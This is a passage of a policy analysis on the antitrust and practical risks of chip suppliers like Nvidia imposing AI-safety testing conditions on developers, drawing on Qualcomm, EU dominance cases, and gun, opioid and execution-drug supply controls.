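The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Qualcomm in 2017 and won at trial. Patent Docs' *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Inc. (9th Cir. 2020)* (2020) reports that the trial judge found, among other things, that the policy was anticompetitive conduct against phone makers and that Qualcomm had a duty to license its patents to rival chipmakers. In *FTC v. Qualcomm Inc* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the judgment.

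The Ninth Circuit found that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its rivals because none of the conditions for the *Aspen Skiing* exception applied. Under that exception, a plaintiff has to show that the company ended a voluntary and profitable relationship, that its only conceivable reason was to exclude competition, and that it was still selling the same product to similar customers. The exception should therefore not apply to a supplier with a genuine safety reason, even if the other two conditions are met.

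The court also distinguished harm to customers from harm to competition. Phone makers might have paid too much, but they were Qualcomm's customers, not its competitors, and they owed the same royalty whichever company's chip they used. Crowell & Moring's *No License, No Chips, No Problem* cites this uniform treatment as a reason to doubt that the policy inherently excluded rivals. According to Mayer Brown (2020), the decision confirms that "hypercompetitive" behaviour is not anticompetitive in itself.

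A safety condition looks easier to defend than Qualcomm's royalties in some ways. Nvidia would earn no royalty from it, and a duty to test every major model would apply whether the developer trained the model on Nvidia's chips or Google's. But Qualcomm was collecting payment for patents it owned, and Nvidia owns nothing comparable in a developer's laboratory. This difference would matter only if the developer first proved harm to competition. Without that proof, an American court would not need to consider whether the condition was wise or whether Nvidia was the right company to impose it.

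Chipmakers cannot be sure the ruling would protect them. The court declined the FTC's request to rehear the case, though FTC (2020) cites the trial judge's finding that Qualcomm had "strangled competition" for more than a decade. *Two Errors in the Ninth Circuit's Qualcomm Opinion* (Cotter, 2020) criticises the court's reasoning and recounts that the Justice Department argued for Qualcomm against the FTC, whose four participating commissioners were evenly split. The decision also binds only federal courts in the western states, including California, where Nvidia is based. A developer in Texas might find grounds to sue in Texas instead.

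### Several suppliers acting together

A joint clause would solve the supplier's commercial problem, because a developer could not escape the clause by switching from Nvidia to AMD. But it would also be far riskier legally. *Brief for the United States*, which government lawyers filed in 1914, quotes the principle that an act "harmless when done by one may become a public wrong" when many do it in concert.

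The Supreme Court applied that principle to private enforcers in *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941). Dress designers were losing sales to cheap copies, which the law did not prohibit, so they formed a guild and refused to supply any shop that sold copies. Guild members made more than 60 percent of the more expensive dresses, and more than 12,000 retailers agreed to the guild's rules. The guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, ran tribunals to hear disputes, and fined members who supplied a blacklisted shop.

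The Court called the guild "in reality an extra-governmental agency" and held that it had broken the law. Even if copying had been illegal, the designers could not have set up their own system to punish it. A group of chip suppliers that set safety rules, sent evaluators into laboratories and cut off offenders would closely resemble the guild, and in many places it would be enforcing duties that no legislature has imposed.

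*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) also involved a refusal to supply, and it dealt directly with safety. A manufacturer complained that its burner had failed a gas industry association's test and been unfairly refused a seal of approval, and that utilities in the association would not supply gas to anyone who used it. The Court allowed the lawsuit to proceed.

The National Society of Professional Engineers made the safety argument more explicitly. It prohibited its members from competing on price, on the grounds that cheap bids would lead to careless designs and dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider this argument. It said that Congress had already decided competition was good for the public, and that exempting dangerous goods and services from the Sherman Act would be "tantamount to a repeal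 of the statute".

This ruling is awkward for AI safety, because many people who want safety conditions think competition makes developers careless. Suppliers who told a court they had agreed on the clause to slow a dangerous race would be making the engineers' argument. They would do better to argue that independent testing helps competition by giving customers reliable information about models. That might be true, but it is not the main reason anyone wants the clause.

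A joint safety clause might not be automatically illegal. The Supreme Court has mostly reserved automatic condemnation for boycotts by powerful companies that want to keep suppliers or customers away from a competitor. A careless developer does not compete with AMD or TSMC, so a judge might examine the clause's actual effects. The clause could still fail that review, as an agreement among Indiana dentists did in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). The dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, arguing that insurers would misread them and deny patients proper care.

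Suppliers could also form an illegal agreement without meeting. In the 1990s, Toys "R" Us persuaded several toy makers not to sell certain products to discount warehouse clubs, and assured each that the others were doing the same. An appeals court treated this as a boycott among the toy makers. TSMC would run a similar risk if it asked Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom to adopt a safety clause and told each designer that its rivals had agreed. AMD could lawfully decide on its own to copy a clause Nvidia had published, but if the two had spoken privately beforehand, it could be very hard to prove that AMD had decided independently.

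Each member of an illegal boycott is liable for all the damages and cannot make the others pay their share. A small chip designer that joined Nvidia in a boycott could therefore have to pay for harm caused mostly by Nvidia's refusal.

Agreeing on a standard carries less legal risk than agreeing on a punishment, but only if the process for setting the standard is fair. *Allied Tube* (1988) concerned the American electrical code, which a private association writes and many governments adopt. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, feared that the association would approve plastic conduit. Opponents of the proposal claimed that plastic gave off toxic fumes in fires. The steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Court upheld a verdict against one of these makers.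 It did not object to private safety standards, but it expected objective expert judgement and procedures that prevent companies with a financial interest from controlling the result.

### Dominant companies in Europe

In the European Union, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. Courts presume that a company with at least half of a market is dominant unless the circumstances are exceptional, and Nvidia's share is above that level in every recent estimate. Dominance is legal, but a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to damage competition, so it is barred from some conduct that is legal for smaller companies.

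Under EU competition law, a dominant firm generally may not stop supplying a long-standing customer whose orders are normal without good reason. United Brands, the owner of Chiquita bananas, stopped supplying a Danish distributor that had taken part in a competitor's advertising campaign, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1978 that this was an abuse. A company asking for access to a dominant firm's facilities for the first time has a harder task. Under *Bronner* (1998), it has to show that the access is indispensable, that a refusal would probably eliminate the company as a competitor in the market, and that the refusal has no objective justification.

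A supplier has more freedom to favor some customers during a shortage. In the oil crisis of 1973 and 1974, BP cut deliveries to an occasional Dutch customer far more than to its regular ones. The European Commission called this an abuse, but the court disagreed, because a supplier may look after its regular customers first. The case doesn't establish that a supplier may also rank customers by how well they test their products.

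*Hilti* (1991) is the most direct European authority on safety. Hilti, a Liechtenstein company, made nail guns and the cartridges that fire them. It made its cartridges hard to buy without its nails, and the Commission fined it 6 million ecus, the predecessor of the euro. Hilti said that other companies' nails were unsafe in its guns. The court replied that British law already punished the sale of dangerous products and that Hilti had never asked the British authorities to act. The court added that it was "clearly not the task of an undertaking in a dominant position" to act on its own initiative to eliminate products it considered dangerous.

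Much of that reasoning depends on whom the condition hurt. Hilti sold nails, and its policy kept rival nails off the market, so the court had good reason to suspect its motives. If Nvidia asked OpenAI to admit an evaluator, the condition would burden a customer rather than keep rival chips off the market, and AMD would be more likely to gain than to lose. On these facts, *Hilti* is a weak precedent against the clause.

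The part about public authorities applies better here. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. A European judge could tell Nvidia to report a careless developer to the Commission and leave the matter to officials. In 2009 guidance, the Commission accepted that safety can justify a dominant firm's conduct but added that setting and enforcing safety standards is normally the job of public authorities.

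Article 102 also gives a developer arguments that do not require harm to a rival. It prohibits dominant companies from imposing unfair terms and from making a sale depend on extra duties unconnected with the subject of the contract. It is debatable whether testing an AI model is connected with buying the chips that train it. The connection seems real when a buyer of 10,000 AI chips plans to train frontier models, but much weaker when the duty covers every model the buyer makes on anyone's hardware. A narrower clause would therefore be safer in Europe, although the broader clause has an advantage in the United States because it treats all chip brands alike.

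European courts could still accept safety as a reason for refusing to supply a customer. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that Google's refusal to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for car screens, could be an abuse of a dominant position, but that Google could justify a refusal if the app would compromise the platform's security. That exception protects the supplier's own product, so it may not help a chipmaker, because an untested AI model does not endanger the chip it runs on.

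A joint clause would come under Article 101, which covers agreements between companies. The Commission's guidelines treat an industry standard favourably if anyone affected can take part, the process is transparent and nobody is obliged to comply. Suppliers who agreed to penalise every developer that ignored their standard would fail the last test.

### Nvidia's promises to China

Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment connects thousands of chips, for $7 billion in 2020. China's market regulator approved the purchase on seven conditions, two of them confidential. The five public ones cover bundling, supply, compatibility with other companies' equipment, open-source software and the protection of information, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026).

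Nvidia must keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and equal terms. It became eligible in April 2026 to ask the regulator to lift these conditions, but they remain binding until the regulator formally does so (Stan, 2026, *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval*).

China opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia in December 2024 and published a preliminary finding against the company in September 2025. According to Nvidia, the regulator concluded that it had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them weaker chips, even though US export controls required it to. Nvidia warns that it could face financial penalties or restrictions on its networking business. The regulator had not published a final decision by early December 2026.

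A safety clause that applied only to Chinese developers would conflict with the promise of equal terms. A worldwide clause would be formally equal, but Chinese laboratories might find it much harder to admit evaluators whom an American company would trust. The preliminary finding suggests that China's regulator looks at what customers actually receive and does not accept obeying another country's law as a defence. Nvidia sells little in China now, so the clause might affect few Chinese buyers, but it could still add a grievance to the regulator's open case.

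The secret conditions have also drawn scrutiny in Congress. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators on 2 December that the company had accepted undisclosed terms, according to The News International's *Nvidia made confidential concessions to Chinese regulators over key technology, lawyer says* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said Nvidia had agreed to keep critical technology outside the United States. A supplier that has made private promises to one government will find it harder to persuade another government that it should enforce rules in the public interest.

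### Current investigations of Nvidia

Any safety clause Nvidia introduced would come while competition authorities were already examining how it treats its customers. The US Justice Department has been investigating its broader practices for years and was still doing so in late October 2026, according to Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that officials were concerned that Nvidia penalised buyers who did not use its chips exclusively. Nvidia says it wins on merit. Moving a developer down the queue for chips for safety reasons could look very much like the conduct that worried those officials.

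The Justice Department is also looking at two of Nvidia's deals. One is the Groq arrangement, in which Nvidia licensed a rival's chip technology and hired its founder without buying the company. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that officials want to know whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review. They could seek fines but are unlikely to undo the deal. The other is the purchase of Hugging Face for almost $13 billion. *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware) reports that officials have asked how the purchase could affect Nvidia's competitors.

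France is closest to a decision. Investigators raided Nvidia's offices there in September 2023, and the French competition authority later warned that the AI industry depended on Nvidia's CUDA software. In July 2026, the authority's chief investigator, Umberto Berkani, said, "We are nearing the end of the investigation," but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). French law allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or about $21.6 billion based on Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue.

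The European Commission's interest seems to be at an earlier stage. Nvidia mentioned broad requests for information from regulators in the EU, the United States, Britain, China and South Korea in its report for the quarter to July 2026. They asked about Nvidia's allocation of scarce chips and its investments in AI model developers, and a safety clause would affect both.

Some evidence suggests that legal concerns already influence what Nvidia offers its customers. In August 2026 it reportedly stopped arranging deals in which it financed AI clouds in return for a share of their revenue, less than two months after introducing them. The Datatech Times' *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals over antitrust fears* (2026) attributes the decision to antitrust concerns. If Nvidia will pause a profitable programme because of antitrust risk, it is unlikely to accept much risk for a safety condition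 that earns it nothing. Its lawyers could also use antitrust risk as an excuse to advise against a clause that its executives did not want.

### Suppliers that own or fund AI developers

Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google competes with developers that rent its chips, so either supplier could gain by penalising a rival developer. An American plaintiff who accused Nvidia of trying to monopolise the market for AI models would need to prove more than this conflict of interest, including a dangerous probability of success, which is difficult while several strong developers compete. But the conflict would make it easier to argue that Nvidia's safety reason was a pretext, and a single exemption for OpenAI might be enough to persuade a jury of this.

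European courts have dealt with this conflict mainly in sport. In Greece, nobody could hold a motorcycle race without the consent of the national motoring club, which also organised races. In *MOTOE* (2008), the Court of Justice held that a state may not give such a body that power unless it is subject to limits and independent review. The court applied similar reasoning in 2023 to rules that let football's governing bodies decide whether clubs could join a new Super League. Bodies that control their competitors' access to a market need transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate criteria. A chip supplier with its own models would probably have to meet the same standard before a European court would take its safety clause seriously.

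*Hilti* is also a much stronger precedent here. If Google refused to rent chips to a rival developer because it thought the rival's model was dangerous, it would be trying to keep a competing product off the market on safety grounds, as Hilti did with competitors' nails.

### Designs that lower the legal risk

The table gives a rough judgement of the risk for different versions of the clause. No court has ruled on any of them.

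| Version | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia alone, same rule for every large buyer | Low | Moderate |
| Nvidia alone, with an exemption for a developer it part-owns | Moderate | High |
| Nvidia, AMD and Google agree to penalise the same developers | High | High |
| An open standards body sets the tests, and each supplier decides alone how to use them | Low to moderate | Moderate |
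| A statute in that jurisdiction requires the condition | Very low | Very low |

*Objective criteria* are the easiest improvement to make. The illustrative clause already has a numerical threshold and duties that are fairly easy to check. The supplier could add a definition of a major release, written notice of a breach, and 60 days to correct it. It should also apply the clause to its own models and to every developer it has invested in. These changes would put little burden on a supplier with honest motives and would give it a record to show a court.

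An *independent assessor* could decide whether a developer had broken the clause. The supplier would then only enforce that decision, and would not need to see a competitor's unreleased model. The assessor's income must not depend on its findings, so it could perhaps charge every large buyer a fixed fee. In Europe, the supplier could go further and act only after a regulator had found a breach of the AI Act. That would largely answer the objection in *Hilti*, but the penalty might come long after the model's release.

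Suppliers could share information but decide separately how to act on it. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement companies to exchange information about customers who were misusing contracts to obtain extra cement, because each company remained free to decide what to do about it. An assessor could similarly publish which developers had failed to admit an evaluator, and Nvidia and AMD would each choose a response without discussing it with the other. The weakness of this approach is that if Nvidia delayed its deliveries and AMD did nothing, the developer could buy from AMD.

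If suppliers want a common standard, they should hand the work to an open body in which developers, independent researchers and customers also vote. Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit Reversal of FTC's Qualcomm Win* (2020) notes that the Qualcomm court also rejected the theory that breaking a promise to a standards organisation could amount to an illegal refusal to deal. A 2004 US law limits the damages a registered standards body might have to pay to the plaintiff's losses, rather than three times that amount, but the companies that take part do not get this protection.

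*Official guidance* can reduce the legal uncertainty before companies sign an agreement. A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. The European Commission can issue similar guidance on new questions. Neither would stop a developer that was refused chips from suing. In 2014 the two US antitrust agencies gave broader guidance, announcing that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. The next year Congress exempted such sharing by statute.

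The Defense Production Act already provides one lawful route to a joint agreement in America. It lets the government bring companies together in a *voluntary agreement* for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general has to find that nothing less anticompetitive would achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It could in principle bring chip suppliers together in the same way if an administration decided that careless AI development threatened national defence.

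A federal statute would be the most reliable protection from antitrust liability, because suppliers that only do what a valid federal law requires are not making a private agreement. Suppliers may also lobby for that law together, since antitrust law protects joint petitions to government even when the companies would benefit. A state such as California could also offer some protection, but only if it clearly stated the policy and actively supervised the companies. An American statute would not bind foreign regulators. China has already treated Nvidia's compliance with US export law as discrimination, and it could treat compliance with a US safety law the same way.

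## What happened when gun makers and drug suppliers policed their customers

Even a lawful safety clause can fail if customers leave the supplier that imposes it or the supplier's staff don't apply it. No chip company has tried one yet, but gun makers and drug suppliers have been under pressure for decades to control where their products end up. Some had a legal duty to do so, and others agreed to it without a law requiring it. The results were mostly disappointing, for reasons that apply only partly to AI chips.

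### Smith & Wesson's dealer code

In the late 1990s dozens of American cities sued gun makers over the costs of gun violence. The Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history from a gun-control campaign, counts more than 30 lawsuits against Smith & Wesson. The federal government was threatening another on behalf of about 3,200 public housing authorities. On 17 March 2000 the company signed an agreement with the federal government, two states, and eleven cities and counties. No law required it to sign, but the lawsuits put it under heavy pressure to do so.

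Andrew Cuomo, then head of the federal housing department (HUD), led the negotiations. According to HUD's *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*, Smith & Wesson would sell only to dealers and distributors who accepted a code of conduct. Dealers would have to wait for a completed background check before each sale, train their staff, carry insurance of at least $1 million per incident and open their records to inspectors. A customer buying several handguns could take one home that day and the rest after 14 days, which would make bulk buying harder for traffickers.

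The code also used existing data. When police recover a gun after a crime, federal officials can trace its serial number to the dealer who sold it. The Treasury Department's *Clinton Administration and State and Local Governments Reach Breakthrough Gun Safety Agreement* estimated that 1.2 percent of dealers sold 57 percent of the guns used in crimes. Dealers would report these traces to Smith & Wesson (monthly, according to a trade-press list by Hausman). If a disproportionate number of crime guns were traced to one dealer within three years of sale, the company would have to act and might stop supplying that dealer. If the company was too lenient, a five-member commission, with only one member chosen by manufacturers, could order it to stop.

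This arrangement was better designed than most proposals for AI chips. The company could use a number from the traces instead of deciding whether a dealer seemed responsible, and the commission could overrule it. But the rules on training, insurance and waiting times applied to every dealer, including the great majority who had sold few crime guns or none.

The agreement infuriated gun owners, and many buyers boycotted Smith & Wesson's guns. NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000), a statement from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, called the agreement "a futile act of craven self-interest". NRA-ILA's *The Smith & Wesson Sellout* (2000) accused the company of leaving its competitors to fight for gun rights alone. The association also warned that the code would apply to every gun in a dealer's shop, whoever had made it. Smith & Wesson then clarified that the duty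 to sell only to customers with safety training applied only to its own products. Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker*, from a group that favours gun control, treated this as proof that the settlement was a sham.

Smith & Wesson's net sales fell 37 percent, from $112.0 million in the year to April 2000 to $70.7 million the following year, according to the company that bought it, Saf-T-Hammer (2001). Gross profit fell 76 percent because production costs fell much less than sales. The company lost $57.6 million, but half of that was a write-down of goodwill, which is an accounting loss and not money spent. Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet* (2001) reported that the company laid off about 125 workers and that Sturm, Ruger overtook it as the country's largest handgun maker. In May 2001 its British owner, Tomkins,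 sold it for $15 million, and the buyer also took over a $30 million debt. Tomkins had paid more than $100 million for it in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Start-Up Acquires Smith & Wesson* (2001).

The boycott does not explain all of this. ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* reported that handgun sales were dropping nationwide, possibly because crime had declined, and that sales at one large Georgia gun shop were down about 20 percent in a year. If the whole market had shrunk that much, Smith & Wesson would have lost about $22 million in sales even without signing the agreement, just over half of the $41 million it actually lost. One shop is a poor guide to a national market, so the boycott's share could be much larger or smaller. The unresolved lawsuits also lowered what buyers would pay for the company.

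Smith & Wesson got little in return. HUD (2000) announced that it would direct housing authorities to prefer guns from makers that adopted the code. But nine of the cities and counties that signed the agreement had already sued the company, and none dropped its suit on the agreed terms, according to Smith & Wesson's *Form 10-KSB* (2002), its annual report. No competitor joined. Glock had taken part in the talks but left before the end, and NRA-ILA (2000) reported that Beretta was also staying out. According to Cuomo, quoted in The Smoking Gun, the other manufacturers decided to wait for the presidential election because they expected George W. Bush to give them immunity from lawsuits. Bush won, and his administration abandoned the agreement. By 2002 Smith & Wesson maintained that the agreement was not legally binding.

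The company could have protected itself better by making its duties depend on what its rivals did. It did this for one promise, under which it had to put technology that recognises the authorised user in all new firearms only if the top eight manufacturers agreed. A chip designer could similarly announce a safety condition that takes effect once suppliers with 80 percent of the market have adopted one. That would reduce the risk of losing customers to rivals, but competition authorities might see the announcement as an invitation to collude.

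### When a gun maker is responsible for its dealers

By mid-2002 about 28 states had blocked lawsuits like the ones cities had filed, and Congress followed in 2005. The U.S. Code's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2022) bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products, and it required courts to dismiss pending cases immediately. These laws removed the main pressure that had led Smith & Wesson to negotiate.

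The immunity does not protect a company that causes the harm by knowingly breaking a law on gun sales. Mexico relied on this exception in 2021, when it sued seven American manufacturers over guns that reach its drug cartels. It argued that the manufacturers knowingly supplied dealers who were selling to traffickers, and so helped those dealers break the law. It also complained that the manufacturers imposed no controls on dealers, such as a ban on bulk sales or on sales from dealers' homes. Smith & Wesson, one of the defendants, had agreed to broadly similar controls in 2000.

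The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico in its suit against gun manufacturers, *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). To aid and abet a crime, a company must do something to help it and want it to succeed. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not shown that anyone higher up the chain knew which dealers were breaking the law. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that the manufacturers could do more to find out, and that responsible ones might well restrict their distributors. But she called a failure to do so "passive nonfeasance", which rarely makes a company an accomplice.

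Kagan contrasted the gun makers with the mail-order pharmacy in *Direct Sales* (1943), which had sold morphine to a small-town doctor, John Tate. The average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, while Tate bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, and it continued after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that law-breaking doctors were using it as a source. The Court upheld its conviction because the pharmacy had actively promoted Tate's illegal trade.

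A chip designer that sells through a server maker and a compute provider is about as far from the developer as a gun maker is from the final buyer. But Nvidia's engineers work directly with some developers, and Nvidia invests in several. If one of them committed a crime with Nvidia's active help, Nvidia could not defend itself by arguing that it sold its chips through middlemen. For now, this kind of liability hardly ever applies to AI safety, because it requires an underlying crime and releasing an untested model is seldom one.

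The ruling also gives suppliers an incentive not to investigate their customers. A manufacturer that collected monthly crime-gun traces would know which dealers were suspect, and would lose part of the defence that succeeded against Mexico. The Court doubted that knowingly supplying a bad dealer would be enough to make a manufacturer liable, so the extra risk is probably modest, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against collecting the traces. Chip sellers have less room to avoid finding out about their customers, because export law can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

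*S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains that Mexico had to argue aiding and abetting because the 2005 act rules out suits based on negligence alone. Chip companies have no such immunity, so Ukrainian victims can at least try a negligence claim against them in Texas. But foreign victims have lost another way to sue. In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), people who accused the Chinese government of persecution had sued an American supplier of networking equipment. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supported Cisco, reports that the Supreme Court stopped federal judges from creating new claims for violations of international law.

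Legislatures can still impose duties on gun makers. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* emphasises that the Mexico ruling did not give the industry complete immunity. A 2021 New York law requires gun companies to have reasonable controls over how they sell and distribute their products, and a federal appeals court rejected the industry's challenge to it in July 2025. A company that knowingly breaks such a law can lose its federal immunity. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately in the Mexico case that Congress wanted the democratic process, not litigation, to set the terms of gun control. Supporters of state-written safety conditions for AI chips make a similar argument.

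### Opioid distributors and suspicious orders

Drug distributors have had a legal duty to watch their customers since the early 1970s. A company that supplies opioid painkillers to pharmacies must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), run a system that detects suspicious orders, and report those orders to the DEA. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. The company may ship a reported order only if it investigates and concludes that the drugs are unlikely to reach the black market.

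In 2008 the DEA accused Masters Pharmaceutical, a distributor that supplied pharmacies across the country, of filling suspicious orders from rogue internet pharmacies. Masters settled in 2009 for $500,000 and promised to install a proper monitoring system. It still failed to perform the reporting duty, which Judge Cornelia Pillard (2017) called "a relatively modest one" in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*.

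The new software set a pharmacy's limit for each controlled drug at the highest number of doses it had ordered in any of the previous six months, and held any order that took the pharmacy over that limit within 30 days. It also held orders that came unusually often or broke the pharmacy's normal pattern. Masters' staff were then supposed to call the pharmacy, check its explanation independently and examine a list of everything it had dispensed in the latest month. They would also review its file for warning signs from site visits, such as a car park full of out-of-state number plates.

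The software worked, but Masters' staff often ignored it. They deleted held orders, or reduced them just enough to avoid triggering the hold. Other times they called the pharmacy and accepted whatever it told them. Even when the pharmacy's answer confirmed the suspicion, Masters sometimes did not report the order. The DEA found hundreds of failures and revoked Masters' registration. Pillard's court upheld the decision in June 2017, almost nine years after the first accusation.

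Such failures happened partly because nobody had explained the duty clearly. Analysis Group's *Making the Right Call*, a consultancy article, notes that in nearly 50 years the DEA had given little guidance beyond the regulation's few words. In the Masters case, the DEA's administrative judge thought that a distributor had to report an order only if the drugs were *likely* to reach the black market, and she found that Masters had substantially complied. The agency's acting head overruled her because a suspicion, he said, needs far less evidence than that. A distributor could reasonably have been confused about borderline orders, but that does not explain why employees deleted them.

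Masters' limits were also weak because they compared a pharmacy with its own past orders, so one that had always supplied addicts and dealers could keep ordering the same large quantities without triggering a hold. A chip supplier that looked only for sudden changes in a developer's behaviour would likewise miss a developer that had never tested its models.

Distributors lacked the data needed to catch such pharmacies. Each could see only its own shipments, so a pharmacy could spread its orders among several of them. The DEA collected reports of all their shipments in a database called ARCOS, but for years it did not tell distributors what their competitors were supplying. Journalists and local governments obtained much of the database through the courts in 2019, and it showed that companies had shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012. Earlier records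 had shown that a single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, received nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills in two years, or more than 20,000 per resident. Anyone looking at the combined data would have noticed this, so the DEA shares the blame.

Distributors also had little to fear. McKesson, one of the largest, paid $13.25 million in 2008 over its failure to report suspicious orders. In 2017, when its yearly revenue was nearly $200 billion, it paid another $150 million over later failures. In 2016 Congress made it harder for the DEA to suspend a company's shipments immediately. National Law Review's *DEA Win Increases Pressure on Wholesale Drug Distributors* describes the Masters ruling as a blow to every registered distributor, but the epidemic had been growing for almost two decades by the time of the ruling.

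Lawsuits by states, cities and counties finally made neglect expensive. In 2022 McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora) completed a settlement to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing. They also agreed to fund an independent clearinghouse that combines their shipment data and shows the companies and state regulators where the drugs are going. Their sales staff may no longer influence decisions about suspicious orders, an obvious precaution after what happened at Masters.

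Courts still disagree about what distributors owed the public. In July 2022 a federal judge rejected a claim by Huntington and Cabell County, West Virginia, where the three companies had shipped about 81 million pills in eight years. A federal appeals court revived the case in October 2025, holding that the state's public nuisance law could cover the distribution of opioids. Ohio's Supreme Court, however, had ruled in December 2024 that state product-liability law blocked two counties' nuisance claims against pharmacies. How much a company has to pay for ignoring the same kind of warning can therefore depend heavily on the state.

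Stricter monitoring has also caused problems. By 2023 pharmacists were complaining that distributors had blocked orders for patients with genuine prescriptions and would not disclose the limits. The restrictions also came too late for many people already dependent on opioids. As pills became harder to get, some turned to heroin and later to illegally made fentanyl, and overdose deaths continued to rise for years.

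### Drugs for executions

Some drug companies have refused customers when no law required it. In January 2011 Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped producing it, and several states began to use pentobarbital in executions instead. Lundbeck, a Danish company that sold pentobarbital mainly for treating epilepsy, supplied the only injectable version approved in the United States. It wrote to states asking them to stop using the drug in executions, with little effect. Campaigners and some investors wanted it to do more.

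In July 2011 Lundbeck replaced its ordinary distributors with a single specialty pharmacy that shipped directly to buyers. Lundbeck reviewed each order and refused those from prisons in states that used lethal injection. Other buyers had to sign a form stating that the drug was for their own use and that they would not resell it without Lundbeck's permission. Later that year Lundbeck sold the product to Akorn, an American company, and required it to keep the restrictions. A chip supplier would need a similar term to bind later buyers.

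Pfizer adopted similar restrictions in May 2016 for seven drugs that states used or might use in executions. It would sell them only to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers, who had to agree not to resell them to prisons for executions. Government buyers had to certify that they would use the drugs only to treat patients. Pfizer also promised to monitor distribution and act on violations. More than 20 other companies had already imposed restrictions, so Pfizer's decision ended the last open supply of approved execution drugs.

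These policies cost the companies almost nothing. An execution uses a few grams of a drug that hospitals buy in much larger amounts, and very few patients or doctors objected to the restrictions. Lundbeck and Pfizer also improved their reputations, at least in Europe.

The drug companies' restrictions made executions harder to carry out. Texas was running out of usable pentobarbital by 2013, and other states postponed executions or changed drugs several times. Executions in the United States fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016. Juries were also imposing fewer death sentences and courts were delaying some executions for other reasons, so the restrictions explain only part of the decline.

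The contracts also failed to keep some drugs from reaching prisons. A distributor sent the anaesthetic propofol to Missouri's prison system by mistake, then pleaded for its return. Missouri gave it back in 2013, after European officials raised the possibility of limiting exports of the drug, which American hospitals use every day. In 2017 McKesson complained that Arkansas had bought a muscle relaxant without disclosing that it was for executions. McKesson refunded the money, but the state kept the drug and executed four men in eight days. In 2018, hours before a scheduled execution in Nevada, a judge stopped the state from using a sedative made by Alvogen. A supplier that discovers a breach after delivery may depend on a court for a remedy, and courts have not been consistent.

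States also found substitutes. Texas and others bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and many states passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret. Some switched to the sedative midazolam, and in 2014 Arizona took almost two hours to kill Joseph Wood with a combination that included it. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad for the first time in March 2025. The United States carried out more than 40 executions in 2025, about as many as before Lundbeck acted. The companies kept most of their own products out of executions, but their effect on the number of people executed seems to have been temporary.

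### Where AI chips fit

The table compares the industries on the features that did most to determine these results.

| Case | Market power | What suppliers could see | Legal pressure | Cost of refusing a buyer | Buyers' substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith & Wesson | Low, with many rivals | Crime-gun traces | Many lawsuits, then immunity | High, because of the boycott | Another maker's gun, the same day |
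| Opioid distributors | High for the largest three together | Their own shipments, later pooled data | Weak for decades, then billions of dollars | Small for most pharmacies | Other distributors; for users, heroin and fentanyl |
| Execution drugs | High, with few approved makers | Orders and signed forms | Little in the United States | Almost none | Compounded drugs, other drugs, other methods |
| AI chips | High for TSMC; high but uneven for Nvidia | Orders and some use data, little about testing | Strong on exports, weak on safety | Potentially billions, but less in a shortage | Rival chips, rented chips, existing stocks |

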